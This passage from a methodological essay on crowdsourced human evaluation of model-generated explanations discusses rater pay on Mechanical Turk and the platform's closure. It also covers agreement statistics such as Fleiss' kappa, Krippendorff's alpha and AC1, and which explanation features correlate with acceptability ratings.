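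With only five people per group, one unusually generous person who scores everything a full point higher raises the group's average by 0.2. One such person can't produce the gap of about one point in fluency, but two generous experts could account for more than half of the 0.74-point gap in how convincing the new method seemed. The groups may also have differed in English or in motivation. Wojciechowski and colleagues call the experiment small-scale.

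The choice of raters depends on who will read the explanations. Ordinary adults are the right judges of whether a text explains why job applicants end up employed. Patients can say whether an explanation of a diagnosis convinces them, but a doctor is more likely to notice that the reason given is medically absurd. Researchers would have to ask both groups and report their scores separately, because an average would not describe either audience.

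### From piece rates to hourly pay

Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so requesters who wanted to offer an hourly wage had to estimate how long a task takes. If a HIT pays *p* dollars and takes *t* seconds, the hourly equivalent is

3600 × *p* / *t*

Wiegreffe and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour and checked the median working time every few batches. The table shows their piece rates as hourly pay, based on the median times from the first round.

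| Contents of the HIT | Pay | Median time | Hourly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two explanations to compare | $0.12 | about 30 seconds | $14.40 |
| One explanation to rate on separate attributes | $0.25 | about 60 seconds | $15.00 |
| Five explanations to accept or reject | $0.20 | 35 to 39 seconds | $18.46 to $20.57 |

Hourly pay came close to the team's target or exceeded it, and annotators tended to speed up later, which would have raised their pay further. The last row shows that raters spent a median of seven or eight seconds on each explanation, including reading the question and the answer.

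For FEB, Marasović and colleagues paid $1 for a HIT with ten instances. Their paper doesn't report working times, so estimating the hourly pay requires assuming how fast people worked.

| Seconds per instance | Hourly equivalent |
|---|---|
| 15 | $24.00 |
| 24 | $15.00 |
| 30 | $12.00 |
| 45 | $8.00 |
| 60 | $6.00 |

A rater had to finish each instance in 24 seconds to earn $15 an hour. This included reading the input, choosing the answer in three of the four datasets, reading two explanations and rating both. The closest comparison is the head-to-head HIT, which took about 30 seconds and required a single choice between two explanations. Having ten instances on one form saved FEB's raters some time, but they had more to do for each instance, so $12 an hour or less seems more likely than $15. Anyone who needed more than about 50 seconds per instance earned less than the US federal minimum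 wage of $7.25 an hour.

### What a batch costs

FEB divided the 360 instances for each model and dataset into 36 forms, and three people completed each form. That makes 108 paid HITs, or $108 before Amazon's fees. All 16 combinations of four models and four datasets would have cost $1,728. For GPT-3, the biggest model, running a single prompt cost $1,050, more than the $432 for rating its explanations on all four datasets.

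The e-ViL researchers put the cost of evaluating one model on one dataset at $108 to $117, almost the same as in FEB, but their batches were smaller. Three people rated each of 300 questions in sets of ten, which makes 90 HITs at $1.20 to $1.30 each. If that includes a platform commission of, say, 20%, the workers received $1.00 to $1.08 per HIT. Even if they received the whole amount, they had to finish each question in about 30 seconds to earn $15 an hour. The work included everything FEB's raters did, plus studying an image and ticking any shortcomings.

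Wiegreffe and colleagues paid $90 for head-to-head comparisons and $187.50 for ratings of separate attributes in a study with 750 HITs. To train their filter, they collected nearly 30,000 yes-or-no judgments through 5,973 HITs. At $0.20 per HIT, this cost about $1,195, or four cents per judgment.

At these prices, many research teams could have afforded larger samples. Detecting a three-point difference on e-SNLI would take roughly 2,900 explanations per model, which would have cost $870 at FEB's rate. Doubling the raters' pay would have added another $870. Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between collecting more ratings and paying raters better, and readers can't see that choice in a piece rate unless someone reports how long the work took.

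### What the median leaves out

The half of workers who are slower than the median earn less per hour. Someone who took a minute over a head-to-head HIT, twice the median time, earned the equivalent of $7.20 an hour. Some people are slow because they are careful, and others because they have a disability or look after someone while they work. According to Kauffman, who turned to Mechanical Turk herself after a serious illness, companies marketed this kind of job to disabled people and carers, among others.

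The timer also leaves out work between tasks. If a worker spends 15 minutes of every hour looking for HITs and requesters reject 2% of what she submits, a nominal $15 an hour becomes about $11. Time spent reading instructions also lowers hourly pay, especially for workers who complete few HITs. If a $1 HIT takes four minutes and the instructions take three, someone who completes two HITs earns $10.91 an hour, while someone who completes 30 earns $14.63. The median rater in e-ViL completed the equivalent of about two HITs.

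Requesters can pay a bonus to everyone whose recorded time puts them below the target hourly pay. Wiegreffe and colleagues already had a script that timed each HIT. Recorded times can overstate the time spent working, since a worker may leave a form open during lunch, but the extra bonuses for a few such cases cost little.

Workers on the platform often earned far less than $15 an hour. More than half of those in a 2016 Pew study made less than $7.25 an hour, according to *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an In These Times article by Krista Pawloski, who worked on the platform for years and became an organizer with Turkopticon. Kauffman also writes that the work was typically underpaid, although a handful of institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines. Workers counted as independent contractors, so they had little legal protection and no right to a minimum wage.

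### Rejections, pay and the quality of ratings

Amazon left the decision to approve or reject a HIT entirely to requesters and let them reverse a rejection within 30 days. It advised them not to penalize workers for mistakes that came from unclear instructions or an honest misreading. This advice is especially apt for plausibility ratings, which have no correct answer. A team may have good reason to leave a rater's judgments out of its analysis, but it can still pay for them. Rejecting the work denies the rater payment and lowers their approval rate.

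It is less clear whether better pay produces better ratings. A piece rate rewards speed however high the rate is, since a rater who clicks twice as fast earns twice as much per hour. Better pay is more likely to help by attracting people. Workers shared information about requesters, and Turkopticon's database had more than half a million reviews. Amazon Web Services also warned that most workers avoided requesters who seemed to reject work unfairly. A well-paying requester with a good reputation could probably attract more experienced workers and use a stricter exam.

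Comparing FEB with the studies by Wiegreffe and colleagues can't show how pay affects raters' work, because the studies differ in much more than pay. A direct test would be to randomly assign workers to one of two piece rates for the same explanations, then compare how long they take and how consistently they rate repeated explanations.

Underpaying raters would be wrong even if such a test showed that higher pay made no difference to their ratings. Raters should also know before they accept a job how much offensive material they will have to read. Half of the SBIC posts that FEB's raters saw were offensive, about five in a typical HIT, and the raters had to read them closely enough to judge what they implied.

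### After Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026. In late August it gave users 35 days' notice that the platform would close on September 30, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The platform closed permanently on that date. Workers had until November 30 to confirm how to receive their remaining earnings, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's notice.

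Mechanical Turk requesters could approve work and pay bonuses until October 30, 2026, and can see their transaction history until January 28, 2027, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). Research teams that never published what they paid should save those records before they lose access.

Nobody can now repeat the published protocols exactly. A rule such as "98% approval and 5,000 HITs" refers to a work history on Mechanical Turk, and a record on another platform means something different because other requesters judged other tasks under other rules. Private block lists and qualifications are also useless elsewhere. Researchers can reuse the exam questions, rating forms and pay targets on a new platform, but if the new scores differ from the old ones, they won't be able to tell whether the platform, the people or the passage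 of five years caused the difference. Since September, teams have no longer been able to measure the difference between the platforms by having the same explanations rated on both in the same week.

Moving an ongoing study may also require approval. Lee (2026), in *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, told researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln to submit a change request to the board that reviews research on human subjects. Even studies normally exempt from full review needed a request if they were still collecting data.

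TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that Amazon named no official successor. Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor are among the companies that now recruit people for similar work. The Next Web describes the newer firms as selling selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents. Prolific is the most obvious candidate of the three for plausibility studies, since Wojciechowski and colleagues had already used it to find lay raters. A company that supplies specialists would suit explanations in medicine or law, but would be a poor choice for everyday questions if the aim is to learn what ordinary readers find convincing.

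A 2024 EU directive on platform work, which covers small online tasks, gave member states until December 2026 to adopt national rules on employment status and management by algorithm. Workers whom a court or regulator classes as employees could gain a right to a minimum wage, which would make low piece rates harder to sustain in Europe.

A team repeating an FEB batch elsewhere can calculate the price from the working time. Three ratings for each of 360 instances make 1,080 ratings. If a pilot study finds that a fairly slow rater needs 45 seconds per rating, the batch takes 13.5 hours and costs $202.50 at $15 an hour. A 30% platform commission brings the total to about $263. At that pace, the original $108 would pay raters $8 an hour.

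## Measuring agreement between raters

A team that repeats a rating study with new people needs to know how often raters give the same explanation the same rating. Researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa (κ) or Krippendorff's alpha (α). Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. But the same ratings can produce an excellent or a poor value, depending on how researchers treat the four answer options.

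### From matching answers to kappa and alpha

The table shows two invented sets of ratings, in which three raters judged four explanations.

| Explanation | Small disagreements | Large disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes, weak yes | yes, yes, no |
| B | yes, weak yes, weak yes | yes, no, no |
| C | weak no, no, no | weak no, weak yes, weak yes |
| D | no, no, no | weak yes, weak yes, weak yes |

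To calculate κ for the small disagreements, start with the share of rater pairs whose answers match. Three raters make three pairs. One pair matches on each of A, B and C, and all three match on D, so the observed agreement is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/4 = 0.5. In general, if *n* raters judge each explanation and *n*ᵢⱼ of them give explanation *i* the answer *j*, the agreement on that explanation is

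*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

and the observed agreement *P*ₒ is the average of *P*ᵢ over all explanations.

Some answers would match even if raters ignored the explanations. The 12 ratings consist of 3 yes, 3 weak yes, 1 weak no and 5 no. If someone draws a rating at random, puts it back and draws again, the two match with probability

*P*ₑ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ² = (3/12)² + (3/12)² + (1/12)² + (5/12)² = 0.306

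where *p*ⱼ is the share of all ratings with answer *j*. Fleiss' κ divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.5 − 0.306) / (1 − 0.306) = 0.28

Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same explanation, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole set. In the nominal version, the distance between two different answers is 1. *D*ₒ is then 0.5. Of the 66 pairs among the 12 ratings, 50 don't match, so *D*ₑ is 0.758 and α is 0.34.

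α is slightly higher than κ only because it never pairs a rating with itself. As *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes, this difference disappears as the number of ratings grows. With the 1,080 ratings of generated explanations in an FEB batch, it is at most about 0.001. A more practical difference, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes in a review of agreement measures, is that α can handle missing ratings. Fleiss' κ requires the same number of ratings for every explanation, which *e-ViL* did not have after discarding some of them.

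Wiegreffe and colleagues published how many explanations received zero, one, two or three votes for acceptability, so anyone can repeat the calculation on real data.

| Task | No votes | One | Two | Three | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1,335 | 1,396 | 1,654 | 1,820 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| SNLI | 3,988 | 1,351 | 1,031 | 1,130 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

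For these votes, the paper's main text reports an α of 0.34 for CommonsenseQA and 0.39 for SNLI. The appendix splits the data and reports 0.32 and 0.40 for the two parts of CommonsenseQA, and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.47 for the three parts of SNLI. The vote counts support the appendix's values. The 0.39 is probably a mistake, since combining three sets with values of at least 0.47 cannot produce a value below 0.47.

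### Answers that have an order

A nominal statistic records only whether two answers are identical, so it treats yes and weak yes as no closer than yes and no. This is why the two invented sets have the same κ, although raters in one set differ by a single step and raters in the other often give opposite answers.

Other versions of α measure the distance between answers differently. Interval α squares the difference between the scores, so with scores of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, a disagreement between yes and no counts nine times as much as one between yes and weak yes. Ordinal α treats two answers as far apart if many of the ratings in the data lie between them, so it doesn't assume equal steps between answers.

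| Statistic | Small disagreements | Large disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' κ, four separate answers | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Nominal α | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Ordinal α | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| Interval α | 0.85 | −0.19 |
| Fleiss' κ, weak answers merged with yes and no | 1.00 | −0.13 |

A researcher could describe the small disagreements as either fair or perfect agreement. The negative values in the last column mean that two ratings of the same explanation differed more on average than two ratings picked at random.

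The choice of statistic can also matter a great deal for real ratings. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), eight volunteers rated 120 sentences about everyday events on a four-point plausibility scale. In one scene, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. The average κ between two volunteers was 0.529 when only identical answers counted, and 0.806 when close answers earned partial credit. The volunteers largely agreed on the order of the sentences but disagreed about the exact category. Interval α is the natural choice for a plausibility score that averages 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, because it uses the same scores. If a study merges the answers before scoring, agreement on the merged answers matters more.

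### When almost every rating is the same

Suppose three raters give yes-or-no judgments of 100 explanations. All three say yes to 97 of them, and two of the three say yes to each of the other 3. Their pairwise agreement is (97 + 3 × 1/3)/100, or 98%. But 297 of the 300 ratings are yes, so chance agreement is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%. κ is therefore (0.98 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802), about −0.01.

The prevalence problem arises when nearly all ratings are the same, which leaves hardly any room for agreement beyond chance, so a few votes determine κ. The table shows three sets of ratings with the same pairwise agreement. In each set, raters split two to one in favor of yes on three explanations. The last column shows AC1, an alternative to κ by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

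| Unanimous yes | Unanimous no | Split | Pairwise agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0 | 3 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| 96 | 1 | 3 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 49 | 48 | 3 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Adding one explanation that every rater rejects raises κ by half a point, so κ depends too much on a single explanation to support conclusions about the raters.

The grammar ratings that Wiegreffe and colleagues collected are probably an example of this. GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA had an average grammar rating of 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so at least 97% of the votes must have been yes, yet α was −0.01. The average for SNLI also rounded to 1.0, but α was 0.39. This difference in α doesn't show that raters understood grammar on one task and not on the other.

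*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar case, in which people checked whether a chatbot's reply referred explicitly to a relationship with the user. They agreed 95.57% of the time, but α was 0.101. Small samples make the problem worse. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives an invented example with six items and three ratings of each, in which changing a single label lowers α from 0.7 to 0.24.

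AC1 uses the same formula as κ but calculates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of yes ratings. This is largest when the answers are evenly split and almost zero when nearly all are yes, because AC1 is based on the assumption that raters rarely guess when ratings are lopsided. A related statistic, AC2, gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. *CAVE* (2025), a study of strange details in photographs, uses AC2 because some of its ratings were imbalanced, and reports 0.76 for ratings of how complex those details were.

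The main objection to AC1 is that lopsided ratings can also come from people who aren't reading. If two raters each click yes at random 99% of the time, they agree on about 98% of the explanations and their AC1 is 0.98, although their ratings don't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Their κ is 0, which correctly reflects this. AC1 is closer to a measure of how often raters give the same answer, which percentage agreement already provides. The most useful report gives κ or α, the percentage agreement and the number of ratings in each category, so readers can tell lopsided ratings from contentious ones.

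Chance correction can also make agreement look too good. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated a combined α by pooling the ratings of all seven attributes. For the explanations that their filter selected for CommonsenseQA, the α values for individual attributes ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, but the combined value was 0.32. Pooling can raise α because it mixes questions with different typical answers. Raters who know nothing about a particular explanation can still agree that most explanations are grammatical and that some other quality is rarer, and this agreement increases the combined α.

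### Agreement in the FEB ratings

Marasović and colleagues report the following values of what they call Fleiss' kappa.

| Explanations by | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC, offensive | SBIC, inoffensive | SBIC, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 770-million-parameter model | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 3B model | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
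| GPT-3 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The values for inoffensive posts are surprisingly high. Explanations of these posts averaged 93 to 97 out of 100, so the prevalence problem should have made κ unstable and often low. An ordinary κ of 0.89 would mean that raters agreed closely on which few of these nearly identical explanations deserved a rating below yes.

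The overall values for SBIC are odd too, because in every row they equal the average of the values for offensive and inoffensive posts. An ordinary κ should be well above that average, because pooling posts with such different ratings lowers chance agreement. If the smallest model's plausibility scores of 21.4 and 94.6 were percentages of yes votes, values of 0.54 and 0.82 for the two kinds of post would give about 0.82 overall, but the paper reports 0.68.

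The overall value would be an exact average if chance agreement were a constant. James describes a statistic that treats it as one, the *S* coefficient of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein, which assumes that raters choosing at random would use every answer equally often. FEB's values probably come from a version of *S* for several raters. If so, they are not comparable with the alphas of Wiegreffe and colleagues, and the prevalence problem does not affect them, so near-unanimous approval automatically produces a high value.

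The paper doesn't say whether the team merged the weak answers with yes and no. Assuming a constant chance level, GPT-3's results on ComVE suggest that the team did. With four separate answers, a value of 0.73 would require all three raters to give the same answer for about 70% of the explanations. The standard error implies that the explanations' average scores varied too little for nearly all of those unanimous answers to be a plain yes or no, so raters would have had to agree unanimously on weak yes, or on weak no, for roughly a fifth of the explanations, which seems unlikely. Merged answers fit the figures more easily. With merged answers, the highest value in the table, 0.89, would mean that two raters agreed about 94% of the time, and the lowest, 0.12, that they agreed 56% of the time.

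Agreement is high on inoffensive posts mostly because they get a stock explanation, that the post implies nothing offensive. Raters who accept that a post is inoffensive have little to dispute in that explanation. On offensive posts, where the explanation has to identify what is wrong, agreement falls to between 0.34 and 0.55.

The missing comprehension question may help explain why agreement on ECQA is lower than on the other datasets, but it can't explain why agreement on GPT-3's explanations is only 0.12. Raters skipped that question for every model, and agreement for the other three models is 0.32 to 0.38.

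GPT-3's explanations may have been more debatable. They averaged 45.1 on ECQA and 42.2 on ComVE, but agreement on ComVE was 0.73. Calculated from the standard errors, the standard deviation of individual explanations' scores was about 27 points on ECQA and 34 on ComVE. So raters on ComVE mostly agreed on whether an explanation was good or bad, while more explanations on ECQA received middling scores. Baghel and colleagues also found the most disagreement near the boundary between plausible and implausible.

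Careless raters could produce the same pattern, and each batch had its own group of raters. If the group that rated GPT-3's explanations agreed well on the gold ones, the problem lay in GPT-3's explanations and not in the raters. But the paper gives only the average agreement on gold explanations over the four batches, and that figure is uncertain for ECQA because the table has 0.45 and the text has 0.34. Marasović and colleagues call the ECQA result the most concerning and leave its cause to future work.

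A 1977 paper by Landis and Koch labels agreement values between 0.41 and 0.6 as moderate and those between 0.61 and 0.8 as substantial. James notes that not all researchers accept these thresholds, and the labels are even less informative for a statistic that corrects for chance differently. A confidence interval would be more useful, and a team can calculate one by repeatedly resampling the explanations and recalculating the statistic.

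### Agreement in comparisons and acceptability judgments

Wiegreffe and colleagues found alphas of 0.2 to 0.5 in their head-to-head comparisons, but alphas of 0.05 to 0.25 when the filter chose GPT-3's explanations.

| Explanations compared | CoS-E | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with crowd-written examples, and the dataset's | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 with researchers' examples, and the dataset's | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
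| GPT-3 with researchers' examples, and with crowd-written ones | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filtered GPT-3, and the dataset's | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The drop in α on CoS-E is partly a prevalence effect, since raters preferred the filtered explanation in 93.5% of their judgments. If the team treated the three outcomes (a preference for either explanation, or a tie) as unordered, an α of 0.25 means that two raters agreed about 91% of the time, compared with only about 68% in the first row, where α was 0.5. In the filtered comparison with ECQA, by contrast, raters preferred GPT-3 in 70.1% of their judgments, but on the same assumption two raters agreed only about 56% of the time, barely above the 54% expected by chance. The overall preference for GPT-3 is clear, but the ratings provide almost no information about which individual questions GPT-3 explained better.

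For acceptability, the next table compares α with the approximate share of yes votes.

| Explanations | Yes votes | α |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 75% | 0.28 |
| CoS-E | 5% | 0.25 |
| ECQA | 55% | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, SNLI | 50% | 0.52 |
| e-SNLI | 85% | 0.15 |

The votes on ECQA are almost evenly split, so prevalence can't explain an α of 0.04. Raters hardly agreed on which of these explanations were acceptable. Refutations of answer options that raters couldn't see may have helped lower agreement, if some raters ignored the refutations and others objected to them.

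α also depends on how much the explanations differ in quality. The 0.28 for GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA covers only its greedy explanations. When the four sampled explanations for each question are included, α is 0.40. The sampled explanations include more obviously bad ones, which are easy to agree on. A study can therefore raise its α by adding some terrible explanations, without any rater becoming more careful.

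### Why dropping raters can manufacture agreement

Wiegreffe and colleagues removed a rater's work if the rater had finished unreasonably fast or if removing it substantially raised α, then had other people rate the same explanations. Speed is a sensible criterion because it concerns how someone worked, but the second criterion judges raters by whether they agreed with the others, which is what α is supposed to measure.

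Suppose careful, consistent raters all accept 40 of 100 explanations and all reject another 30. The remaining 30 merely restate the answer, and two thirds of the raters accept restatements while one third reject them. Two raters agree on about 87% of the explanations, and κ is 0.72. If the researchers drop everyone who rejects restatements, κ rises to 1. The share of yes votes rises from 60% to 70%, and the share of explanations that pass a rule requiring three out of three yes votes rises from about 49% to 70%. The model looks better and the ratings look more reliable only because the researchers excluded raters with a reasonable opinion.

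Dropping the raters who agree least with the group raises α even when everyone clicks at random, because some raters match the group less often by luck. Replacing them gives the researchers another chance to keep raters who happen to match.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that an agreement value calculated after filtering describes the remaining subset and is not a corrected value for the original task. One annotator in that study named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, but the paper argues that even such sparse annotation can carry information.

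Researchers can choose exclusion rules before they see any agreement figures, and base them on evidence of carelessness that doesn't depend on taste, such as impossibly short working times, wrong answers to questions with a defensible right answer, and contradictory ratings of the same explanation shown twice. Low agreement with other raters can be a reason to review someone's work, but it shouldn't be the reason to delete it. Researchers should report α and the plausibility scores with and without the excluded raters. *e-ViL* reports that extra filtering barely changed the scores, which is more reassuring than a higher α would have been.

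### Noise or real differences between people

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise if it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal if people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Researchers should try to reduce noise, but if they remove real differences of opinion, the score no longer represents the people it is supposed to.

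Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe studied why annotators disagree by asking them for their reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), 48 native English speakers labeled 122 sentence pairs and explained every label they chose, with at least ten explanations per pair. In one pair, the speaker in the first sentence is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One person labeled the pair a contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter. Another chose the same label because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third pointed out that a person can be tired of both seasons.

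All three readings are defensible. In about 13% of the pairs, people chose the same label for very different reasons, so matching labels can hide differences. Only six responses had explanations showing that someone had plainly misread the sentences. This is good evidence that real variation exists, but not that noise is rare in general, since the team had controlled the quality of its workers and chose 110 of the 122 pairs because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

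The pattern of disagreement also helps show whether it is all random noise. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), individual annotators had stable tendencies, and some pairs consistently agreed or disagreed. Random slips can't produce these patterns, although a consistent misunderstanding of the instructions could.

There is also good evidence that some disagreement is noise. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators explain their labels for sentence pairs, then judge whether their own and each other's labels and explanations were valid. Agreement (α) was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after they checked their own work, and 0.69 after they also checked their peers'. The first increase is stronger evidence of error, because annotators were rejecting their own labels. But peer review raises agreement whenever a majority rejects a minority's label, even if the minority is right.

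Having the same people rate items again is the most direct way to separate differences of opinion between raters from inconsistency within each rater. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the six busiest annotators rated some of their images again five months later. Their old and new ratings correlated at 0.788, significantly higher than the correlation between different people, so some of the disagreement reflected stable differences between annotators. But the correlation was well below 1, so part of the disagreement would have remained even if all the annotators had held the same opinions.

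These two correlations can be used to estimate how much of the variation in one rater's scores comes from each of three sources, under a simple model: quality that all raters recognize, the rater's stable personal taste, and noise. Two raters' scores share only the recognized quality, while one rater's repeated scores also share the rater's taste. If the correlation is 0.4 between people and 0.8 within a person, then 40% of the variation is shared quality, 40% is taste and 20% is noise. If both correlations are 0.4, there is no sign of personal taste and 60% is noise. The repeats should come long enough after the original ratings that people don't remember their answers, since memory would inflate the estimate of taste.

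To find out why raters disagree, researchers can ask for a one-sentence reason on a sample of ratings, or add an "unclear" option for people who can't judge. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* points out that an "unclear" response is neither a negative judgment nor a missing one. Without that option, someone who doesn't understand a question may pick weak yes or weak no, and the answer will look like an opinion. Researchers can also clarify the instructions and collect new ratings. If raters disagree about explanations that merely restate the answer, then agree once the form says that restating an answer doesn't justify it, the original question was ambiguous. However, the clearer form measures a narrower idea of plausibility that the researchers have chosen.

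### When low agreement is acceptable

Averaging reduces both noise and differences in taste. If the correlation between two individual ratings is *r*, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3, the reliability of the average rating is 0.56 for three raters and 0.81 for ten. James cites work on this "k-rater" reliability and notes that figures for single raters often underestimate how stable the combined ratings are. Even so, an average of three ratings with *r* = 0.3 is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular explanation is good.

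Comparing two models is easier than evaluating a single explanation, because rating errors partly cancel out over hundreds of explanations. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) therefore recommends its three-rater setup for comparing systems but not for evaluating single answers. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), five people rated explanations for 30 claims. Alpha was 0.36 for how misleading the explanations were and 0.10 to 0.13 for informativeness, soundness and readability. Based on Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement on rankings, the paper argues that the ranking of the methods was still reasonably stable. This is plausible, since a strict and a lenient rater can rank methods identically. But the sample is small, and another group of raters might have different tastes.

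### Why high agreement is not enough

Agreement shows that raters responded to something in common, but that may not be whether the explanation justifies the answer. Raters who counted the words in each explanation would agree almost perfectly, but their counts would not measure plausibility. Raters can also reach a high α because they all approve of fluent sentences or all believe the same false statement.

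Changes to a study can also raise agreement for the wrong reason. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labeling videos with AI suggestions, notes that higher agreement may come from less arbitrary variation or from the loss of meaningful variation. If a plausibility study showed raters a suggested score, they might agree more because they read the explanations more carefully or because they all accepted the suggestion.

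Researchers can include explanations with known faults to find out what raters respond to. They could take a good explanation and reverse a crucial fact, or attach it to a different question, while keeping its length and style the same. If raters still agree that the altered explanation justifies the answer, their high α is a sign of a shared mistake.

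## Features that raise ratings without improving the explanation

Raters may give higher ratings to fluent, long or confident text, or to any argument for an answer they already believe. Researchers usually look for these effects by checking which features correlate with high ratings. This is easy but can be misleading, so a few experiments have deliberately changed a feature instead.

### Grammar and other correlates of acceptability

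Wiegreffe and colleagues compared acceptability votes with the ratings of each attribute. They pooled five sets of 250 explanations: GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA and SNLI, and the human-written ones from CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. With three ratings per explanation, this gives 3,750 ratings per attribute, though some attributes have fewer.

| Attribute | Correlation with acceptability | Ratings |
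|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 | 3,750 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 3,750 |
| Supports the answer | 0.22 | 2,943 |
| Factuality | 0.17 | 2,958 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | 1,761 |
| New information | 0.05 | 3,750 |

Raters seemed to care more about grammar than about support for the answer, and hardly at all about learning anything new, though grammar's lead may come almost entirely from differences between the five sets. CoS-E got about 35% yes votes for grammar and 5% for acceptability, while GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA got nearly 100% and about 75%. Raters also had other reasons to reject CoS-E's fragments, which contain little information and often fail to support the answer. Even if grammar had no effect on acceptability within any set, the sets' averages alone would produce a pooled correlation of about 0.28. The same calculation gives about 0.22 for generality, and in both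 cases this is most of the reported value.

When nearly all explanations do well on an attribute, its correlation with the overall rating can also understate how much it matters to raters. If 99% of the grammar votes for a model are yes and 75% of its acceptability votes are yes, the correlation can't exceed about 0.17, even if raters reject every ungrammatical explanation. A correlation near zero would then show only that raters saw almost no bad grammar. Current models rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so grammar can't explain much of the difference between their scores, however much raters care about it.

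Later ratings depended most on substance. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 use facts from a database of everyday knowledge to explain the correct answers to questions from CommonsenseQA and from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Three crowd workers rated each explanation on seven-point scales.

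| Attribute | Correlation with acceptability, CommonsenseQA | Correlation with acceptability, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient to justify the answer | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Refutes the other options convincingly | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Factuality | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Supports the answer | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| New information | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Grammar | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Conciseness | 0.09 | 0.60 |

These correlations are probably too high. Each rater scored both the attributes and the overall acceptability of an explanation, so a rater who liked an explanation may have scored it higher on everything, and a generous rater would have given high scores throughout. Agreement between raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12 for CommonsenseQA and 0.15 for OpenBookQA), so correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 must partly reflect differences between the raters. The order of the attributes is more informative than the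 size of the correlations, at least on CommonsenseQA, where acceptability correlates much more strongly with sufficiency than with grammar.

### Predicting approval without seeing the question

Wiegreffe and colleagues built their filter by training a classifier to predict which of GPT-3's explanations all three raters would accept. The classifier's input was the question, the answer and the explanation. For comparison, they trained another version with only the explanation as input.

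The table gives each method's average precision, which is high when the method ranks acceptable explanations near the top. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a constant guess scores about the percentage of explanations that are acceptable.

| Basis of the ranking | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 31.8 | 14.5 |
| Probability that GPT-3 gave the explanation | 45.6 | 32.7 |
| Explanation only | 54.1 | 30.6 |
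| Question, answer and explanation | 64.0 | 47.6 |

On CommonsenseQA, the classifier that never saw the question achieved about 69% of the full version's improvement over a constant guess, and on SNLI it achieved about half. Much of what raters approve of can therefore be predicted from the explanation's text alone.

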